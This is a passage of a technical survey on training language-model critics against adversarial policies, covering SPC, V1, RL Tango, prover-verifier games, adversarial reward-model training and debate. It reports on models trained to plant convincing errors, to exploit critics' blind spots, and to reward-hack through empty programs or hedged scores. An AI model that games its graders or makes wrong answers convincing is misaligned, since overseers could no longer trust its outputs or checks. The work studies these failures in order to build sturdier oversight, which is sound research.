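A weaker critic can sometimes teach the policy more than a perfect one. The biographies in *RLAC* initially contained about 34 claims, 12 of them false. A critic that challenged one claim at random would pass 65% of such biographies, and 71% of those with only ten false claims, so removing two errors would raise the policy's average reward. A perfect critic would always fail both, so the reward would not rise until the policy happened to write a biography with no errors.

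### SPC: a critic and its training opponent

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), saw a critic get worse after a one-sided round. Their policy, a "sneaky generator", plants errors in maths solutions for the critic to spot. It serves only to give the critic hard examples and is not meant for deployment. Both models began as copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues first trained the policy on about 13,000 examples of planted errors and the critic on about 21,800 short critiques.

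The game works as follows:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and the method picks one of its steps.
2. The policy chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if the solver succeeds in at least 75% of its attempts from the original and in none from the altered step.
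4. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step, and gives a verdict. If it catches the error, it earns 1 and the policy earns −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the problem is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. Grouping the digits in pairs gives 01, 01, 10 and 01, so the answer is 1121. The policy changed this to 11121, and the critic detected the extra digit.

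The critic also judges sound steps, so it can't win by flagging everything. The policy loses whenever its alteration fails the solver test. When Chen and colleagues left failed alterations out of the policy's training, 12.1% of its alterations after one round broke the solution, compared with 25.4% when failed alterations were included. The changes that are hardest to catch are probably close to harmless, so a policy trained only to avoid being caught drifts toward them.

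The critic's average accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. But the second round worked only after Chen and colleagues changed the pairing.

| Who played in round two | Policy's win rate | Critic's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Updated policy against updated critic | 13.2% | 72.0% |
| Updated policy against original critic | 32.5% | 77.7% |

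The fall from 76.8% to 72.0% is unlikely to be chance, because the test has 3,400 steps and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy also fell, from 75.0% to 71.6%, in another version that didn't train the critic on right and wrong critiques of the same step. The 0.9-point rise in the successful second round is within the margin of error, although scores on two other tests rose as well.

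### Why did the critic get worse?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic had little to learn from the one-sided game and may have overfitted. The fading gradient described above can't be the whole explanation, because they choose the critic's training data so that half its verdicts are right and half are wrong, however rarely the critic loses. Also, a missing signal would probably leave the critic at about 76.8%, not make it worse.

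The few games the critic lost may have been bad training examples. Suppose 2% of the steps counted as errors are sound, because the solver failed by bad luck, and the critic rightly passes them. Each one counts as a win for the policy. These steps make up 6% of the policy's wins when it wins 32.5% of games, but 15% when it wins 13.2%. Filling half the data with the critic's losses would then teach the critic to reject more sound steps.

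The new pairing also changed whose critiques went into the training data. In the successful version, the original critic wrote all the critiques, and Chen and colleagues then retrained that critic on both rounds. The failed version mixed critiques from two critics. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching the players' strength.

It also doesn't show how uneven a game can be before the imbalance does harm. The first round was already one-sided, with the policy winning only 20.6% of games, yet it produced most of the critic's improvement. In that round, the policy mainly learned to beat the critic it had faced. Its win rate rose from 20.6% to 32.5% against the original critic, but only from 12.1% to 13.2% against the updated one.

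### The same critic can drift both ways

Average accuracy can hide large changes in how the critic judges steps. Chen and colleagues also tested the critic on PRM800K, which contains short, human-labeled solution steps, and on DeltaBench, which contains much longer reasoning by models such as DeepSeek's R1. Each test used equal numbers of sound and flawed steps.

| Critic | PRM800K: errors caught | PRM800K: sound steps passed | DeltaBench: errors caught | DeltaBench: sound steps passed |
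|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| After round one | 86.1% | 59.4% | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| After round two | 76.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% |

After one round, the critic had become more nitpicky on PRM800K, where it flagged more correct and flawed steps alike, and more lenient on DeltaBench, where it flagged fewer of both. A change in how often the training answers were flawed should push the critic in the same direction on both tests, so it can't easily explain these opposite shifts. The second round reversed most of the shift on PRM800K but little of it on DeltaBench.

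The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate improved throughout, from 42 to 46 to 52 points on PRM800K and from 10 to 18 to 21 points on DeltaBench. A critic that guessed at random would score zero, so even the final critic was weak on the long reasoning in DeltaBench.

The finished critic can still help a solver it wasn't trained with. Chen and colleagues had it check each step of a solution and made the solver rewrite rejected steps, up to five times. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 78.0% to 83.0%. A smaller model distilled from R1 improved from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH500, but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on the harder 2024 AIME. None of these tests measured what would happen if a policy intended for deployment were trained against the critic.

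### Keeping the game close

Choosing a suitable opponent is one way to avoid a one-sided game, but there is little evidence for it outside SPC. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained a pool of models through duels on maths problems. Accuracy was 87.5% when opponents were chosen to be closest in skill, 86.1% when they were chosen to be furthest apart, and 85.7% for a single model trained alone. A schedule that gradually concentrated on harder opponents reached 87.8%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the best opponent may be somewhat stronger than the model it faces.

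*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) gives another reason to avoid very strong opponents. Their strategies may differ so much from the policy's that playing against them disrupts its learning. This could happen even when the policy sometimes wins.

Training against a very weak opponent causes a different problem. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains a policy to resist critics that try to talk it out of right answers. When the misleading critic had too little training, the policy's rate of resisting it rose from 24.0% to 56.3%, but a single round of the game improved the policy's maths little or not at all. A nearly even win rate therefore doesn't guarantee useful practice.

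A trainer can also slow down the side that is ahead. Bou and colleagues keep a running average of how often their critic correctly distinguishes reference answers from the policy's. Once the average passes a threshold, they skip the critic's updates until the policy catches up. They also limit consecutive skips so that the critic still trains on some of the policy's new answers.

Their reward also helps because it is a probability rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Even when the critic recognises every answer by the policy, it may give one a 2% chance of being a reference answer and another 4%. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so this small difference still produces a full-sized update. This division also magnifies noise, so the method works only if small differences in the critic's scores reflect real differences between the answers.

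Another approach builds the balance into the reward. In *Seirênes* (2026), an adversary adds misleading hints to problems that a reasoner tries to solve. The adversary gets the most reward when a hint makes the reasoner fail a problem it can normally solve. It gets little reward if the reasoner usually fails even without the hint, because the failure is then weak evidence that the hint worked. If the reasoner succeeds with and without the hint, the update is small, so the adversary isn't penalized heavily when a problem is too easy.

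*DUEL* (2026) tuned one training weight to keep both sides competitive in a game about images and text. The challenger won about 60% of the time at first, but by step 2,000 the solver was winning about 65%. That left the challenger with about 35%, close to the win rate that worked in SPC. A steady win rate doesn't by itself show that both sides are still improving, because it could also stay steady if neither were.

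### V1: answers that are easy to judge

The policy and critic can both gain from an easy reward when the critic is rewarded for accuracy, but not when the game is zero-sum. RARO's tie option was an extreme case, because a tie rewarded both models regardless of the answer's quality.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, describe two such traps in a four-billion-parameter model that both writes programs and judges them. For each problem the model writes four programs, and test cases decide which are right. A right program earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model then reads the programs in pairs and gives each a score v between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right program and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward for judging a program is

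1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise,

averaged over the pair. Training weights writing and judging equally.

Singh and colleagues describe an "Empty Solution Loop", in which a model that judges its own programs may drift toward writing empty or trivially wrong ones because they are easy to judge. If both programs in a pair are empty, the model can correctly score each 0 without any analysis and earn the full reward. To prevent this, training uses a pair only if at least one program is right. A model that writes only empty programs then has no pairs to judge and earns no reward.

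The exact cause of the loop is uncertain. The update for a written program depends only on the tests, so the model gets no direct reward for writing programs that are easy to judge. Any drift toward such programs presumably comes through the weights that writing and judging share. Hard problems would make the drift worse, because when all four programs fail, the writing rewards are all zero and do not counteract it. Yang and colleagues stopped a similar loop by rewarding right answers in the same run, but the model in V1 already had such a reward, so that remedy may not always be enough.

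The other trap is the "Safe Bet Collapse", in which the model gives every program a score of 0.5. Without the 0.2 cut-off, this score always earns a reward of 0.5. Singh and colleagues say the model tends towards it because it is never very wrong. But it doesn't earn the highest average reward unless, as far as the model can tell, a program is equally likely to be right or wrong. If a program has a 70% chance of being right, for example, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average.

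The trap is more likely that the model gets stuck answering 0.5. Before it can judge programs, it loses nothing by giving that answer. Once it always does, every answer earns the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. The cut-off removes this trap because an answer of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average.

Singh and colleagues report that, in a version that judged programs one at a time, the quality of the written programs collapsed when they removed the cut-off. The cut-off affects only the judging reward, so the collapse supports the idea that damage spreads through the shared weights. They give no figures for that run, and they don't report a run without the pairing rule.

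The pairing rule could encourage lenient judging. At least half the programs in the remaining pairs are correct, so a model that scores every program 1 gets at least half the judging reward. If half the pairs contain two correct programs, it gets three quarters. However, the easiest way to get such pairs is to write correct programs, which is the goal of training.

The main results used both rules. Singh and colleagues compared the model with one trained only on writing, using the same number of samples.

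| Test | Problems | Gain in right first answers |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | +2.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 131 | +2.7 points |
| CodeContests | 165 | +8.7 points |

The gains on LiveCodeBench are about eight and four problems, so they could be noise. The gain on CodeContests is about 14 problems. On all three tests, joint training also beat a version whose judging data came from the model before training, which suggests that it helped the model to judge its current programs.

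Training can also collapse for a much simpler reason. With an earlier prompt, the model wrote so many comments in its code that it hit the length limit. Those programs received zero reward, and training collapsed. Singh and colleagues fixed this by adding one sentence to the prompt, instructing the model to keep its reasoning out of the code.

### RL Tango: separate rewards in separate models

*RL Tango* avoided both kinds of failure with two separate seven-billion-parameter models. Its critic received reward mainly for verdicts that matched the answer key, and its policy always received reward for a correct final answer, so worthless output that was easy to judge could not earn much reward.

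Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the critic soon learned to call every solution incorrect. As one of several adjustments, Zha and colleagues weighted verdicts on right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of how often each kind occurred. If 10% of solutions are right, each verdict on a right solution counts three times as much as one on a wrong solution. Right solutions then carry 25% of the total weight instead of 10%, so a critic that always answers "incorrect" would get 75% of the reward instead of 90%. A critic that judges four in five solutions of each kind correctly would get 80%, which is now the higher reward.

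The critic also trained alone for 40 steps before its scores affected the policy. After that, the policy got three updates for every critic update, because the policy learned more slowly. This is another way to keep two models learning at a similar pace, although here the policy doesn't have to beat the critic.

Over five maths benchmarks, the policy's average accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. On MATH500 it was 81.4%, compared with 74.6%. The policy matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO after 60 updates instead of 200. The total is about 120 updates if the critic's warm-up and later updates are included, and the critic also had to mark every solution. The score on the 2025 AIME rose from 10% to 20%, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 30.

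RL Tango was stable partly because its critic had little influence, which shrank during training. With GRPO, the critic's scores for individual steps started with 10% of the weight in the policy's advantage, and this share decayed exponentially to 0.1%. Zha and colleagues chose the decay to reduce the risk that the policy would exploit the critic. The main runs also lasted only 200 policy updates. They show that a critic can speed up early learning without destabilising it, but they provide little evidence about long runs in which the critic supplies most of the reward.

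*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) divides the rewards in a similar way. The critic is rewarded for correctly detecting errors, and the policy for sound steps that lead to right answers. The paper reports gains on the 2024 AIME of 7.3 points for a seven-billion-parameter model and 10.0 points for an eight-billion-parameter model.

Zha and colleagues also tested whether both models needed to keep learning. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to join the last letters of a list of words, a task whose steps a program can check. With the policy frozen, the critic improved at first and then levelled off, because it kept seeing the same kinds of solution. With the critic frozen, the policy made no progress for about 20 steps, while the critic's inaccurate scores misled it. It improved once the answer key had more influence than the critic, but still finished below the baseline. When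 both models trained, the policy reached the highest accuracy and the critic improved at judging single steps and whole solutions.

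## Does a critic become harder to fool over repeated rounds of attack?

Most of the methods described so far update the critic while the policy is still changing. Training can also proceed in rounds. In each round, the critic learns first and then stays fixed while the policy searches for answers that fool it. Those answers then go into the next critic's training data. If the critic learns something general from each attack, the next attack should take longer to succeed.

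### Why the critic should move first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the game behind this approach. The critic, called the verifier, has to answer a yes-or-no question that is too hard for it alone. The policy, called the prover, is more capable and sends the critic a message. The critic is rewarded for answering correctly, and the policy is rewarded when the critic says yes, whether or not that is correct. A critic is complete if some policy can always get it to say yes when the answer is yes, and sound if no policy can get it to say yes when the answer is no.

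In one test, a ten-by-ten grid contains a small plus sign that is either red or blue. The critic has to decide whether the sign is blue but can look at only part of the grid, so it relies on the policy to indicate where to look.

Suppose the policy fixes its messages first and the critic adapts to them. The policy's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the critic gives to blue. If half the signs are blue and the messages carry no information, p is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the messages let the critic assign p = 0.9 to blue signs and p = 0.1 to red ones, the loss rises to 1.20. The policy therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

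The outcome changes if the critic fixes its rule first. Suppose it commits to looking where the policy points and answering "blue" only if it sees a blue plus there. If there is a blue plus, the policy's best move is to point to it. If there isn't, no message will make the critic answer "blue". Anil and colleagues proved that if the critic is capable of such a rule and commits before it sees the question, the equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound ones. If both models choose at the same time, the complete and sound outcome is still an equilibrium, but there can also be one in which the critic ignores the policy, because neither model can start a useful exchange alone.

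Calculating how the policy would respond to every change in the critic takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained both models with ordinary alternating updates. To test whether the critic would hold up if it had to commit first, they froze it and optimized either the policy or the messages themselves against it. At least 99% of the critic's yes answers were right. A critic trained with a policy that always tried to help it said yes to every false claim.

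### A round of training in the 2024 experiments

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the critic-first game to language models from the GPT-4 family. The task was grade-school maths with known answers, which they already considered relatively easy. A single policy plays two roles, and should write convincing solutions that are right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. Unlike SPC's policy, this one is meant for use after training, in its helpful role.

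OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a sneaky policy's wrong solutions to an age problem from different rounds. Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the policy reasons correctly until the last step, where it multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. In round 3, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first uses the 5 from the problem where it should use 3.

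Each round has four steps:

1. A new critic starts from the same initial model as in every other round. It trains on solutions from the initial policy and from the policies of all earlier rounds, with each earlier round contributing equally. Half the solutions from each source are right and half are wrong. The critic minimises −log σ(score of right solution − score of wrong solution), plus a small penalty that keeps its scores near zero.
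2. The critic's weights stay fixed while a new policy, also started from its initial model, trains against it. A prompt assigns the policy one of the two roles at random, and reinforcement learning rewards it for solutions that fit the role and score well.
3. Training stops when wrong solutions from the sneaky role score as high as right ones from the helpful role. Some runs lasted a fixed number of steps instead.
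4. The policy's solutions go into the pool for the next critic. No weights carry over.

The policy and the critic train on separate halves of the problems. The critic always trains on the same number of solutions per problem, so each round supplies a smaller share of them as rounds accumulate.

This procedure only approximates the critic-first game. A true first mover would anticipate the policy's best response when choosing its rule, but this critic learns only from past attacks. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the equilibria of their game are complete and sound too, but the proof assumes a policy that can produce any solution to any problem. They have no guarantee that training neural networks will reach such an equilibrium.

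### What restarts avoid and what they cost

The policy's goal is fixed within a round, so neither model reacts to a half-finished change in the other, and a rise in the policy's reward can't come from a change in the critic. Balancing right and wrong solutions keeps a changing share of wrong answers from pushing the critic toward nitpicking or leniency. Including solutions from earlier rounds guards against forgetting, as the replay buffer did in RARO.

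Repeated rounds don't stop the cycling by themselves. In the two-flaw game, suppose the initial policy gets a place wrong in 60% of biographies and a date wrong in the rest. The first critic does best by checking only places, so the next policy moves all its errors to dates. Place errors then make up 30% of the pool, so the second critic checks only dates, and the policy moves its errors back to places. Over successive rounds, the share of place errors in the pool changes to 53%, 40% and then 52%. The share approaches one half, but each new policy still gets all its errors past the critic it was trained against.

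*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) separately tested restarting the policy and pooling data across rounds when training on preferences. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters, while the policy had 410 million parameters and the critics had 70 or 160 million. Over four rounds, the best method restarted the policy each round and trained each new critic on all the data collected so far.

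When the policy started each round from its final weights in the previous round, it overoptimized again in the second round. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four because its answers had lost much of their variety. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady gains on average, but did not rescue the runs that had gone badly wrong.

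The evidence for mixing old data with new is weaker. Pooling the data from every round gave the fourth critic four times as much data as the first. Wolf and colleagues also kept the total constant by sampling from all rounds, which is closer to the method in the 2024 experiments. The results were only slightly better than with the newest data alone, so most of the benefit of pooling may have come from the extra data. Gains also shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

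Restarting the policy from the initial model discards useful learning along with unwanted behavior. The final policy can therefore be only as good as one round of training can make it, although its training signal may be better. Because the critic is frozen during each round, it can also become outdated before the round ends, so the stopping rule matters. The method also needs an answer key to balance the critic's data and to decide whether a solution fits the policy's role.

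### Three rewards for the policy

Kirchner and colleagues compared three rewards, which differ in how they weigh the critic's score against correctness:

- **Convincing first:** a solution that scores above the average for its batch earns the difference if it fits the role and loses it if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1.
- **Correct first:** a solution earns its score if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't.
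- **Convincing only:** a solution earns its score, right or wrong, and there are no roles.

Suppose a policy in the helpful role writes four solutions whose scores average zero.

| Solution | Critic's score | Convincing first | Correct first | Convincing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

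The convincing-first reward gives a correct but unconvincing solution less than a wrong but convincing one. This ordering breaks an assumption of the equilibrium proof, but the reward worked better in practice than the correct-first reward. Under the correct-first reward, the sneaky role learned quickly to be wrong but only slowly to be convincing. The number of training steps it needed to fool the critic fell between rounds 1 and 3 and didn't begin to rise until round 5.

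Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed distinct styles, which would let the next critic separate most right solutions from wrong ones without checking any maths. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the convincing-first reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. Under the correct-first reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. A sneaky policy could easily fool a critic that relies on style by copying the helpful policy. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have improved the results of the correct-first reward.

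The convincing-only reward is closest to ordinary training against a reward model. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the policy's solutions were correct, and the next critic learned from solutions sampled throughout the run. Overoptimization generally began later in each successive round, although with a critic 1/1,000 the size of the policy it sometimes began earlier than in the round before. Critics between 3/1,000 and 1/100 of the policy's size benefited most. Their resistance carried over only partly to attackers trained with the other two rewards, against which they became harder to fool in some rounds but not in others.

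### Attacks on the finished critics

With the convincing-first reward, the sneaky role needed more steps in later rounds to find wrong solutions that convinced the critic. This could be because it shared its weights with the helpful role, which was learning the opposite task. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers with no helpful role, using each of the three rewards. For the two rewards with roles, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful policy's right ones. For the convincing-only reward, it counted as successful once accuracy fell below 20%.

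The attackers also needed more steps against critics from later rounds, so weight sharing was not the whole explanation. The results depended heavily on the critic's size, measured by pretraining compute.

| Critic's size relative to the policy | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced a weak policy with solutions that were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks could still break the critic until round 4 |
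| 1/100 | No attack broke the critic after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The critic became no more robust, and the policy was accurate but hard to follow |

The smallest critic may have been unable to check the solutions. A policy trained against it answered the question about Shawna's father with long runs of repeated phrases and a total of 385 dollars. A policy may more easily predict the mistakes of a critic its own size. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings at either extreme, because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the 1/1,000 critic.

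A policy and critic of equal size can train together, as in RLAC, where an outside check verified whether each flaw the critic alleged was real. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, the critic's own score determined how convincing a solution was, so its blind spots directly affected the policy's reward.

Later critics also did better in a test without an attacker. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the helpful policy and checked whether the one the critic scored highest was right. It was right more often in later rounds. But each critic judged solutions from its own round's policy, so part of the improvement may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

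### Could people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues trained the policy to produce solutions that people can check, a property they call legibility. They asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were right, in at most 45 seconds each and without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgments. They excluded problems that the policy always got right or always got wrong, about a third of the total in each round, and four participants who did no better than chance.

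When OpenAI trained a policy only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimized ones. Over the rounds of the game, by contrast, people judged the helpful policy's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, people found that policy's solutions as easy to check as the initial model's, although the policy had become much more accurate.

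The evidence that later sneaky solutions also fooled people is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten participants had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. Fatigue may explain part of the decline, although practice should have improved their accuracy in later rounds. In the same pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds of the convincing-only reward.

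GPT-4's ratings of short passages support the view that the flaws became subtler. The average rating of passages in sneaky solutions rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low. We would expect this pattern if a single error remained in an otherwise sound solution, like the misplaced 5 in the problem about Shawna.

### The loss of accuracy and a 2026 remedy

OpenAI reports that the prover-verifier game improved the policy's accuracy by about half as much as training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. Together, these figures would imply that the initial model's accuracy was about 40%.

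Sharing weights between the roles may explain part of the loss, because the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round as the sneaky role got better at giving wrong answers. The policy also had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a clear solution.

Accuracy and usefulness to weaker models can also conflict without such a game. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave two small models longer and longer openings of each and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked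 eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so the two don't always conflict.

Kim and Lee tried using separate models to solve problems and to write solutions the critic could check. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter solver only for correct answers and froze its weights. A second model, the translator, then rewrote the solver's work for a 1.5-billion-parameter critic. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it saw the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. As in the 2024 work, the models restarted each round and the critic trained on a mix of old and new outputs, though newer rounds counted more.

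| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, without a separate solver | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Sneaky translators also needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit. In Kim and Lee's experiments, the ordinary game achieved only about a quarter of the solver's gain, compared with half in 2024, and they stopped it at round 4, when the sneaky policy could no longer match the helpful one's scores. Their models, training algorithm and critic loss all differed from those used in 2024. They also note that their ordinary policy had no room to reason before writing its solution,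 which may explain much of the gap.

More basically, they did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total, which is 168. The faithful translation from round 8 states that the library lent 42 books and then 126, and gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translation gives the same two numbers and answers 126. The faithful version is much shorter than the one from round 0, but it no longer shows the addition, which would let a reader see which answer is right.

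Separating the translator from the solver also preserves the solver's errors. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator has to defend those answers too. The translator's reward falls as a wrong answer scores further above the group's average, which should discourage it from making errors convincing. But any below-average score earns −2, and in groups of four every above-average score earns more than that. The translator therefore still gains by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. Users would depend on the critic to catch these cases, and Kim and Lee don't report how often it does.

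### Robust to which attacks?

A critic's measured robustness depends on how hard people have tried to break it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried several attacks on the same reward model and used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. An attack succeeded if the attacked model gave the higher score to the answer that the larger model scored lower.

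| Attack | Success on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, run three times longer than was best | 8% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 19% |
| A policy trained to attack | 100% |

The first attack alone would have made the critic look fairly robust. The successful attacker trained on the scores of two reward models. It looked for answers that the target scored above average and the second model scored very low, which suggests that the target was wrong. Against large published reward models, it found answers that earned high scores by repeating the prompt, leaving out punctuation or inserting gibberish into a long text.

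Bukharin and colleagues then added the attacker's answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples, about 1,000 per round, and retrained the model from scratch each round. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. A policy could also improve against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before its quality declined. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Their attack can't find errors that both reward models share, however, so its failure doesn't show whether such errors remain.

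The same reasoning applies to the 1/100 critic in the 2024 experiments. Three kinds of attacker failed to break it within 8,000 steps, which is good evidence that it had become harder for those kinds of attacker to fool. Kirchner and colleagues describe their tests as "far from complete". They did not try attacks that use the critic's weights, or the methods people use to get around chatbots' safeguards. Their definition of soundness also covers only attackers of the same kind as the helpful policy, so a critic could meet it and still fail against a stronger model.

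Results from the board game Go suggest that more rounds might not be enough. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes many rounds in which a Go program learned to withstand the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against it. The final program had learned to resist the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one could still beat it. Errors in judging who won were not the problem, because the rules of Go determine the winner.

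## Can a critic be trained when no one can check the answers?

No rulebook or answer key settles whether a short story or a research plan is good. A critic would be most useful for work like this, which people find hard to judge unaided, but training the critic also requires a reward. If another model judges the critic's objections, the critic may get more reward for persuading that judge than for finding real faults. A further model could check the judge, but that model would need checking too.

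This regress has to end somewhere. The check can't simply be removed. When the critic in *RLAC* learned from random labels, the biography policy ended slightly worse than it began. Some methods use a frozen judge model and treat its verdicts as correct. RARO relied on expert answers instead, although its rewards kept oscillating on poetry. In debate, the judge is weaker than the models it judges, and researchers look for rules that reward honesty more than lying.

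### Critics for writing

Kim and colleagues trained a policy and a critic with eight billion parameters each. A frozen judge, OpenAI's much larger open model gpt-oss-120B, did all the scoring. Before giving the score that trained the critic, the judge rated four things: the quality of the critique, how well the revision followed it, how much the targeted aspect improved, and whether both texts stayed faithful to the instruction.

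One of the paper's examples shows why the judge needs to see the revision. The policy had to rework a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shapes its plot and characters. The feedback from an eight-billion-parameter critic was to add a former rival, link calligraphy to freedom, and show the journey's effect on society in the ending. The feedback from a 32-billion-parameter critic was to redesign the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue together. The judge model rated the larger critic's advice slightly higher, at 9.00 against 8.33 out of 10, but gave the policy only 3.50 for following it, against 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

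Training alternates between the two models for three rounds. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, the policy revises the draft once for each critique, and GRPO updates the critic on the four scores. The policy then revises a fresh set of drafts with the updated critic's help. The judge model picks the revisions that are better than their drafts, this time without seeing the critiques, and DPO trains the policy on 2,000 of them.

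| Critic that guided the policy's training | Policy's score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 72.33 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 75.41 |
| Eight-billion-parameter critic, trained once and then frozen | 75.96 |
| The same critic, updated every round | 76.72 |

The large untrained critic accounts for 3.08 of the total gain of 4.39 points. Critics trained with a different policy, a smaller Qwen or Llama model, did worse than the large untrained one, at 75.08 and 74.62. This supports the idea that a critic has to fit the policy it advises. The content of the critiques also mattered. Before any policy training, the trained critic's advice raised a draft's score by 2.78 points, while advice written for a different draft raised it by 0.55, less than revising with no advice.

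Human readers also preferred the co-trained version to the one with the frozen trained critic. A majority of three student annotators favoured the co-trained version on 36 of 50 prompts and the other version on 5.

But updating the critic may not explain all of that advantage. The co-trained policy learned in three stages, each time from revisions by its latest version, while the policy with the frozen critic learned in one stage from revisions by the original policy. Kim and colleagues did not run three stages with a frozen critic, so some of the extra 0.76 points may come from using revisions by a more recent policy.

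They tested the frozen judge less thoroughly than the frozen critics. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, scored 800 of the same revisions. It shared the judge's top choice for 89.5% of prompts and agreed with the judge on 77.9% of the pairs that neither had tied. But all these revisions came from untrained models, which could not yet have learned the judge's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader also agreed with stronger models on 83% of medical criteria before training, and the policy still exploited it. The human preferences make gross exploitation unlikely over three rounds, but they are little evidence of what would happen over thirty.

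### Training debaters to win

A judge might be harder to exploit if it hears from both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about short stories. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model each defended an assigned answer, one right and one wrong. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater made an opening speech and then responded to the other.

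Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, then froze it. A debater's reward is the judge's final confidence in its side, whether or not that side is right. During training, the debater writes two versions of each speech, the debate continues from both, and the researchers compare the judge's average confidence at the end. A modified form of DPO then makes the speech with the higher average more likely, by an amount that depends on the difference in confidence.

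Training raised the debaters' win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, even though the debaters received no reward for improving it. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a single persuader, which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. It also became more convincing, and its win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

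| What the judge reads | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One persuader | 68% |
| Two persuaders in separate sessions, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two persuaders side by side | 75% |
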